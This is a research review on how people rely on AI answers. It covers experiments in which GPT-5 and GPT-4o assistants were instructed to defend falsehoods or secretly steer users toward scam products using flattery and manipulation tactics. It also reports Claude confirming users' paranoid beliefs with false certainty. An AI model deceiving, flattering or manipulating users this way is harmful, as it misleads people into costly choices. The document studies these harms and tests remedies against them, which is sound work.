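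The humans were not experts, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. In about half of the conversations, they had chosen the other answer themselves. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans.

Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Nearly all of those advised by GPT-5 guessed correctly. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, but this belief made no clear difference to how often they agreed with their adviser. GPT-5's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from participants' deference to a machine, although a comparison based on their own guesses can't rule out automation bias.

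### When the truth had an advantage

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, conversation should give people some protection against being misled. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and fifth conversations, where they could separate the effect of a claim's truth from that of the assistant's track record. People who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was true and 71 per cent when it was false.

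This advantage was larger for people who had been more confident. The estimated advantage of truth was about 1 percentage point for someone 50 per cent confident in an answer and about 17 points for someone 90 per cent confident, mainly because people who were confidently right became harder to mislead. Bare hints showed no such advantage, so it seems to depend on the exchange of arguments. People who look something up are usually unsure, as Gaudreau was about his support number, so they belong to the group for which the advantage was smallest.

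Some falsehoods were hard for models to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half the size it has on day ten. The right answer is day nine. Models instructed to argue for day five conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. If a model follows instructions to mislead more reliably, users may have fewer chances to see it concede.

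In Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, a difference that fell just short of significance. Truth may be less of an advantage when the adviser is a model, possibly because the model argues well for either side.

### Flattery, and people who resisted

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, label the tactics used in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the clearest link to successful persuasion. When the assistant's opening message flattered the user, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for whether the user initially disagreed. Misleading statements were also linked to successful persuasion.

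Nobody assigned flattery at random, though, and a model may flatter people who already seem receptive. Flattery is also unlikely to be the main reason the assistants succeeded. GPT-5 flattered users in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it.

Students who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not.

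These results have limits. The finding that people do not adjust without feedback comes from psychology students with an average age of about 21, because everyone in the adult sample got feedback. Participants earned no money for right answers, and the researchers told them not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. The puzzles were hard and covered topics, such as billiard balls, that few people have strong feelings about. Similar studies usually find shifts of 5 to 15 percentage points in people's views, while the helpful assistant in Experiment 1 shifted confidence by 48 points.

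### Explanations written to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of invented reasons in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3.

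One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said that this was true and described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. This supports the prediction that invented detail makes a falsehood more convincing. But the researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the best, so the average hallucination probably has a smaller effect on belief. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were also less effective at making people believe false headlines.

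Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that people who already think a headline is false can't change their rating much when an honest system agrees, but can change it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The result therefore doesn't show that lies are more persuasive than truths when ratings have equal room to change in either direction.

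*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also reports that people who claimed to know a headline's subject well were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. It also describes a second group, who rated trivia. The researchers counted one example, "The black box in a plane is black", as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation they labelled deceptive was correct. This casts some doubt on the trivia results but not on the headline results, which came from different participants.

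### Assistants with something to sell

An assistant may not need to tell many falsehoods to manipulate people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Some were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop, and others were deciding how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work.

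Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping decisions, one harmful option was a nonexistent product with the low price and few reviews of an online scam. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good option. A third assistant had the same rule plus a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

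| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim raised the share of harmful choices by about 30 percentage points in both areas. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two shopping figures, which would make that effect about 26 points.) The list of tactics did not increase harmful choices, though it may have made the assistant's motive easier to notice. In the shopping decisions, 29 per cent of people who used the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 per cent for the plain manipulative version. Most people still called both versions helpful.

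The tactical assistant fabricated information in 3.9 per cent of its replies about shopping and 1.9 per cent of its replies about emotional matters. It more often tried to please users or divert their attention. Sabour and colleagues did not compare true claims with false ones, so their experiment measures the effect of a hidden aim, pursued by whatever means. A shop that writes its assistant's system prompt could apparently steer buyers without much hallucination.

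The purchases were hypothetical and the products had no names, so participants had no money to lose and nothing to look up. Real buyers would have more reason to check and more ways to do so.

### More claims, less accuracy

The largest of these studies is about political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The models tried to persuade people of an assigned position, and the researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

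The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points. GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than seven other instructions. It moved opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

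When instructed to give facts, a recent version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

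The study did not assign people true or false versions of the same argument, so it doesn't show whether the false claims persuaded people. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of reliable ones, and the true claims among them could still account for the whole effect. The study does suggest that a developer who trains or instructs a model to persuade may get more falsehoods without asking for them, and these hallucinations would serve a manipulator's purpose.

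### The missing two-by-two test

A direct test of whether confident wording amplifies the effect of misleading advice needs four groups, because amplification is an interaction between wording and honesty. An assistant would give half of the participants honest advice and the other half a planted falsehood. Within each half, it would sound confident with some people and hedge with others.

In these studies, every assistant with a hidden aim tried to be persuasive, and no group used one that made the same false case while admitting doubt. The studies therefore show how much harm a hidden aim can do, but not how much of that harm comes from the assistant sounding confident.

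The experiment with headlines comes closest to measuring amplification, because it tested honest and deceptive verdicts, each with and without a reason. The analysis allowed for an interaction between these two factors, and the 0.32 points seem to be the size of that interaction for false headlines. If so, the experiment measured amplification by invented detail rather than by confident wording. It also measured how much people believed the headlines, whereas amplification is defined in terms of wrong acts.

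Jones's hints allow a rougher comparison with conversation. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, students who had no feedback and at first disagreed with the assistant came to agree with bare hints 25 per cent of the time when the hints were true and 32 per cent when they were false. After conversations, they agreed 81 per cent of the time when the assistant's answer was true and 48 per cent when it was false. Conversation therefore raised agreement by 16 percentage points for false answers and 56 for true ones. The comparison is imperfect because the true answers all came from helpful assistants and the false ones from unhelpful assistants, but it suggests that a model's skill in argument can increase agreement with lies, and with true answers even more.

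The best evidence on confident wording itself is still the experiments in which readers believed hedged answers less. It is reasonable to guess that a hedging assistant would also mislead fewer people in conversation, but these experiments don't rule out that a long, detailed argument might persuade people even if it began with "I am not sure".

### The case against alarm

People became harder to mislead when they learned the results. In Experiment 1, the unhelpful assistant's success with students who disagreed with it fell from 56 to 35 per cent over the first four conversations. In Experiment 3, after four of its falsehoods had been exposed, it talked 21 per cent of students out of a right answer they were sure of, which was not reliably more than chance. But ordinary users seldom get such prompt and authoritative feedback.

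A change of mind in a study may also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, which is a lot for a conversation of about nine minutes. Fading matters for an election campaign but hardly at all for a fraudster, who only needs the victim to believe him until the payment goes through.

A changed rating also does not always lead to action. No one in these studies bought the fitness tracker, which did not exist. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which models changed what people bought and persuaded them to give to charity, so changed beliefs can lead to action. They also cite research by Hackenburg and others, including *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), as evidence that models can sway political opinion as effectively as expert debaters. Evidence that models can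 change opinions does not show that they can get someone to read out a card number.

The assistants in these experiments also had instructions to mislead. A company or a criminal who runs a chatbot can give such instructions, but a fraudster who posts a false number on message boards cannot. A model may repeat his number to victims, but it has no instructions to defend it and may withdraw it if they question it. Meta AI presented Gaudreau's number as genuine without any such instructions, as far as anyone knows, but these experiments do not measure how often that happens.

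## Trials of remedies: hedging, sources, explanations, highlighting and forced pauses

Quick feedback made people harder to mislead in the experiments with deceptive assistants, but an ordinary chatbot cannot provide it because it cannot identify which of its answers are false. Developers can more easily change what appears on the screen by adding hedges, links or coloured warnings, showing the model's reasoning, or making people wait for the answer. Researchers have tested all of these, almost always on mistakes that the model made by itself or that the researchers wrote into its answers. Whether a remedy also protects people from falsehoods planted to deceive them depends largely on how it works.

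### Rejecting wrong answers and keeping right ones

A remedy can make people reject more wrong answers just by making them reject more answers overall. Underreliance means rejecting a right answer, or accepting it less readily than the model's accuracy warrants. The invented figures below compare two warnings on 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
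|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Warning mainly on doubtful answers | 70 | 12 | 82 |

Both warnings make people reject more wrong answers. But the warning on every answer lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, and people make fewer good decisions than without it. With the warning on doubtful answers, people reject two more right answers and six more wrong ones.

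A blanket warning can still be worthwhile when mistakes do serious harm. In the table, it leads people to reject 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so it does more good than harm if acting on a wrong answer is more than four times as damaging as rejecting a right one. Phone numbers can easily meet this condition, because distrusting a genuine one wastes only a few minutes.

### "I'm not sure, but"

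How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on its opening phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". These figures measure how people interpret the phrases, not whether hedging leads to better decisions. That depends on whether the hedges appear on the answers that are wrong.

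Microsoft's design guidance recommends hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". It cites a 2024 experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and could follow its links or search the web. For two groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of some answers with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The table shows the estimated share of questions that people answered correctly.

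| | When Copilot was right | When Copilot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Within the first-person group, hedging lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and raised it by about 8 when the answer was wrong. The impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers but lowered it by 12 on right ones, so more of its effect was a general loss of trust. The researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance, so the exact differences are uncertain. Across all eight questions, first-person hedging raised accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent, still no better than the 74.2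 per cent achieved by people who had no AI.

Hedges also led some people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web themselves for 34 per cent of hedged answers, compared with 23 per cent of unhedged ones.

The researchers chose which answers to hedge, but a working chatbot would have to select them itself. Fastowski and Kasneci found that repeating a falsehood can make a model less uncertain, so a chatbot could easily fail to hedge a planted falsehood.

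The 2024 experiment found no sign that readers who are used to hedges take an unhedged answer as a guarantee. People whose chatbot sometimes hedged resisted its unhedged wrong answers about as often as people whose chatbot never hedged, or more often. But eight questions may be too few for people to learn to rely on the absence of a hedge.

A developer could avoid the problem by hedging every answer of a risky kind, such as every phone number for a company's help line. This would work even if the model's confidence were high, but users would trust genuine numbers somewhat less. Microsoft warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's actual users.

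### Red and green numbers

A developer can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer in colour. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured the overreliance that such marking is meant to reduce. They asked 90 people to compare pairs of cars and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. On the first four pairs, people who searched with GPT-3.5 did as well as those who used an ordinary search engine, and they took about half as long overall. On the fifth pair, the model tended to confuse the cargo space with the seats up with the larger space with the seats down. Only 47 per cent of its users chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those who used the search engine.

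The second experiment gave 120 people a model-based search tool. One group saw plain answers, a second saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 per cent or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the pair where the model tended to make mistakes, 26 per cent of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red and 58 per cent of those who saw both colours. All three groups did about equally well on the two easy pairs, so highlighting helped people reject wrong answers without making them noticeably worse at using correct ones.

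Highlighting worked because more people asked follow-up questions. Of the 19 people with plain answers who began the difficult task by asking for a direct comparison, at most two asked a meaningful follow-up question. With highlighting, 15 of 31 did.

The second query helped because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get a correct answer. Asking again may not help when the model has found false information on the web, such as a fraudster's phone number, because it will probably find the same information again.

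Highlighting, like a selective hedge, depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong, so the fraudulent number might not appear in red. A model copying digits from a page it has just retrieved is likely to assign them a high probability, because the digits are already in its input. The version with two colours could then show the number in green. A hurried reader might think this meant somebody had checked the number, when it meant only that the model was confident in the digits.

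### Links and reasons

Links to sources could help even when a model's answer is confidently worded, because they give the reader something else to consult. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately and together. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

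| Theta's reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An answer and an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An answer and three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All of these | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

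Whether adding an explanation to the sources helps users depends on how accurate the model is. When half of the model's answers are wrong, people are right 52.6 per cent of the time with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, the figures would be 69.2 and 74.2 per cent, so a developer who wanted users to be right as often as possible would include the explanation. But the explanation also raises agreement with wrong answers from 68 to 77 per cent, which would help a manipulator too.

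Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Sources also made people more confident after Theta gave a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 for people without sources.

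All the sources were real and most were accurate, so a reader who clicked the links in a wrong answer could often find a page that contradicted it. When an answer repeats a planted falsehood, the link may lead to the page where someone planted it. A reader who checked ChatGPT's claim about hot dog eating would have found the same claim in Germain's article, which was ChatGPT's source.

Sources can still protect readers from planted falsehoods when the model's answer expresses no doubt, but only if readers open them and judge where the claim came from. A personal website is weak evidence for a sporting record, and an anonymous post is weak evidence for a cruise line's phone number. Kim and colleagues did not test sources that supported a falsehood.

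### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions, which came from three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

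They suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This could work even when the model isn't unsure, but only if the falsehood contradicts something else in the answer. A false population figure may contradict other figures, but a false phone number won't contradict anything unless the real one also appears. A manipulator can also write a page that is carefully consistent.

Explanations might even make tampering harder to notice. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had one model explain another's forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve the accuracy of the judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on any of five tasks. When the researchers altered the data behind the forecasts, explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging the forecasts as unreliable. This test is closer to planting than most trials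 of remedies. It gives a reason to run the experiment on people, but it does not predict what they would do because the judges were models.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Some chatbots show the steps that supposedly led to an answer, which should let a careful reader find mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

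People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the cases with contradictions and 66.3 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the cases with sound reasoning. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

Readers' difficulty noticing omissions matters because a chatbot may pass on a planted falsehood without contradicting itself or inventing a detail. For example, it might reason that a number must be Royal Caribbean's real help line because several pages list it, without mentioning that those pages are anonymous posts. Similarly, the chatbots that described bixonimania left out the papers' own warnings. If readers are as poor at noticing gaps in factual answers as in moral ones, displayed reasoning will give them little protection.

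They may be better at it. Participants could not look up the right answer to a moral question, and some may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. People noticed 50.4 per cent of errors when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Tone had no clear effect on whether they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. Confident wording seems to have made people less watchful without making them more convinced, which gives limited support to the idea that wording amplifies overreliance.

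Another model could check for gaps for the reader. Six models that received the same reasoning found between 30 and 68 per cent of the omissions. In a further test, a prompt specifically about omissions caught 90 per cent of them but also falsely flagged half of the sound reasoning. People would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on half of all good answers, or to distrust everything. A checker that reads only the reasoning also cannot detect a fraudulent page. It would have to look at the page, or preferably at a source that the manipulator does not control.

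### A search engine beside the chatbot

People with a search engine next to the chatbot can look for such a source themselves. Everyone in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had one, so the experiment does not measure how many mistakes the search engine prevented, but many remained. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 visited none.

People who searched the web were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had taken each of the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many pages give Asian elephants, as the chatbot did when it was wrong. Someone who found one of those pages could reasonably have stopped looking. This is the closest these trials come to a planted falsehood supported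 elsewhere on the web, although the pages were honestly mistaken and accurate ones were also available.

Consulting a second AI system may add little accuracy, even though the people who did so were more accurate overall. Yazan and colleagues separated differences between people from differences between one person's questions. They found that these people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did. This suggests that they are better at such questions anyway.

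The experiment also illustrates how distrust can cause underreliance. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also its right ones. By contrast, people more familiar with AI terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right. This is a correlation, so teaching people AI terms might not have the same effect.

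Search brings in outside evidence, so it can correct a planted falsehood even when the model is fully confident in it. It works best when there is a well-known place to find the truth, such as Royal Caribbean's own website, and badly when the thing searched for doesn't exist, such as a Facebook support number.

### A less friendly chatbot

Making a warm chatbot neutral would probably reduce people's agreement with its right answers as well as its wrong ones, much as a blanket warning does. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was warm, with emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!". The estimated increase for right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

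A neutral style has the advantage over hedging and highlighting of not depending on the model's knowledge, so it would apply to a planted phone number as much as to an unintended error. But since warmth did not affect whether people checked, a neutral style would give them no new evidence for telling the two apart.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In 2021, before chatbots became common, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published a test of ways to slow people down, which they called cognitive forcing. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People disliked the versions that worked best, and the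 measures mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard.

A later experiment suggests that answering first can also cause underreliance. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray agreed with an AI less often afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. People may be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it.

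That reluctance may not be enough against a persuasive chatbot. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before they talked to the assistant, yet many still gave up right answers they had been sure of. No group skipped this step, so answering first may still have protected some of the other students.

A forced pause does not depend on the model being unsure, but it leaves people with only what they already know unless they use it to look for outside evidence. That is enough for the bat-and-ball problem, where a pause should work equally well whether the error is accidental or planted. But Rivlin could not have worked out Royal Caribbean's phone number by thinking, so a pause would have helped him only if he had used it to find the number on the company's own site. Liao and Sundar's compulsory verification button is more promising in this respect because it makes people check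 instead of merely wait.

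## Evidence from real use: surveys, conversation records, audits and court filings

Surveys, conversation logs, audits and court records give some idea of what happens outside experiments, where the interface doesn't force people to verify an answer and no researcher has arranged for the chatbot to be wrong. None of these sources compares similar people who received different answers, so they are better evidence that overreliance occurs than of what causes it.

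### What people say about trust and checking

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49 per cent said they did (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Of these users, 86 per cent search for information with chatbots and 42 per cent get medical advice from them. Thirty-seven per cent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. Pew published no question about whether users check the answers.

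Pew asked about distrust only among people who don't use chatbots. Forty-five per cent of them gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason for not using them, and another 30 per cent gave it as a minor one. Many of the most suspicious people therefore don't use chatbots. Experiments usually give every participant one, so their participants may be warier than real users.

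Some adults who don't use chatbots still read AI answers. In the same survey, 60 per cent of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11 per cent of all adults read them without using a chatbot.

People also use answers that they don't rate as very accurate. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In it, 34 per cent of adults used chatbots for health, and 15 per cent of all adults did so to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the health users, 47 per cent found the information extremely or very helpful and 48 per cent found it somewhat helpful. An answer can seem helpful and still be wrong, however. In the survey for a Pew report published in April, only 18 per cent rated chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them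 very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked employees directly whether they check AI output. The survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Yet 54 per cent of all respondents were wary of trusting AI, and the figure for employees' trust in AI at work was similar.

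Two thirds is the share of employees who reported using AI output at work without checking it, so it doesn't measure how much of that output goes unchecked. The report's summary does not give how often they did this, and the figure could include both someone who once pasted an email without rereading it and someone who never checks anything. The figure for mistakes may be too low, because employees can report only the mistakes they discovered.

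### Checking when it seems to matter

In a smaller survey, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected open-ended written answers from 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. The main analysis excluded the five who had never used a language model. Sixty-eight per cent said they had personally come across hallucinations.

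Hallucinations had not led most people to give up on chatbots. Trust was unchanged for 49 per cent, slightly lower for 20 per cent and much lower for 31 per cent. Many said they trusted a chatbot for some purposes and not others. One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put that trust at 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct.

Ryser and colleagues call this calibrated trust, and it does resemble the rule that checking is worthwhile when an error would have serious consequences. But the survey did not measure whether any answers were right, so it cannot show that people's trust was calibrated. A person can check every important answer and still be badly wrong about how often the chatbot errs.

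Checking only what seems important also leaves people open to fraud. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied heavily on it for "everyday questions or purchasing decisions". Asking for a cruise line's phone number is an everyday question, but a false answer can be expensive. Another participant checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, a habit that would miss a well-written planted falsehood.

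The survey also shows how unreliable people's accounts of their own checking can be. Of the respondents, 38 per cent said they always verify the information, 51 per cent said sometimes and 11 per cent said never. Some who claimed to check everything then admitted that they accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically. About a third of Yazan and colleagues' participants visited no ordinary web pages, well above the 11 per cent in the survey who said they never check. Some of those participants may have consulted another AI system instead, so the difference only weakly suggests that people overstate how much they check.

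The results also depend on who was sampled. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82 per cent of their participants already knew that models hallucinate. By contrast, fewer than a third of users in the EY AI Sentiment Index, an international survey they cite, said they regularly verify AI output. Ryser and colleagues' survey also changed some people's answers, because it included an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

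### A week of conversations with Claude

Conversation logs don't rely on people remembering what they did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

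To protect privacy, models rather than people read the conversations. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Opus also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

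Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was more common on personal subjects, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

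People often handed over decisions willingly. Some asked what to say to a partner or a date, sent Claude's text word for word and came back for the next instruction. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others suspected that someone was spying on them, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Some of these users then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected. Most of those who adopted such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

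Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and next most often through false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Confident wording was therefore common in these conversations, but the study did not compare them with similar ones in which Claude hedged, and someone convinced of a conspiracy might have ignored a hedge anyway.

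In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the theory that human ratings can reward a model for agreement and false certainty, although people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know whether this was because of a change in the model, the users or the kind of people giving ratings.

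### How far to trust the automatic count

Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a generous test on a four-level scale, because it counts one rating of "moderate" and one of "severe" as agreement. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the system had wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would have produced about 750 false cases, or two thirds of the total. The agreement figure does not rule out an error rate that high.

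Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice seldom come back to report it. This is a convincing argument about missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the rates.

The method is also poorly suited to finding planted falsehoods. A classifier that reads only the conversation can recognise a delusion about secret agents, but it cannot tell a false support phone number from a real one, and the victim has no reason to write anything more to the chatbot before calling. The study also does not measure how often people accept ordinary factual errors, because most are too plausible to stand out in a transcript.

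### What the 45 per cent counted

Audits examine the answers themselves, which auditors can check against the facts. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one such audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Working in 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Professional journalists took part in the work.

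The best-known result is that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. One news site reported this under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but the 45 per cent includes faults other than false statements, such as the lack of a usable source. The table separates the figures.

| Share of answers with | |
|---|---|
| Any problem, however minor | 81% |
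| At least one significant issue of any type | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A major accuracy issue | 20% |

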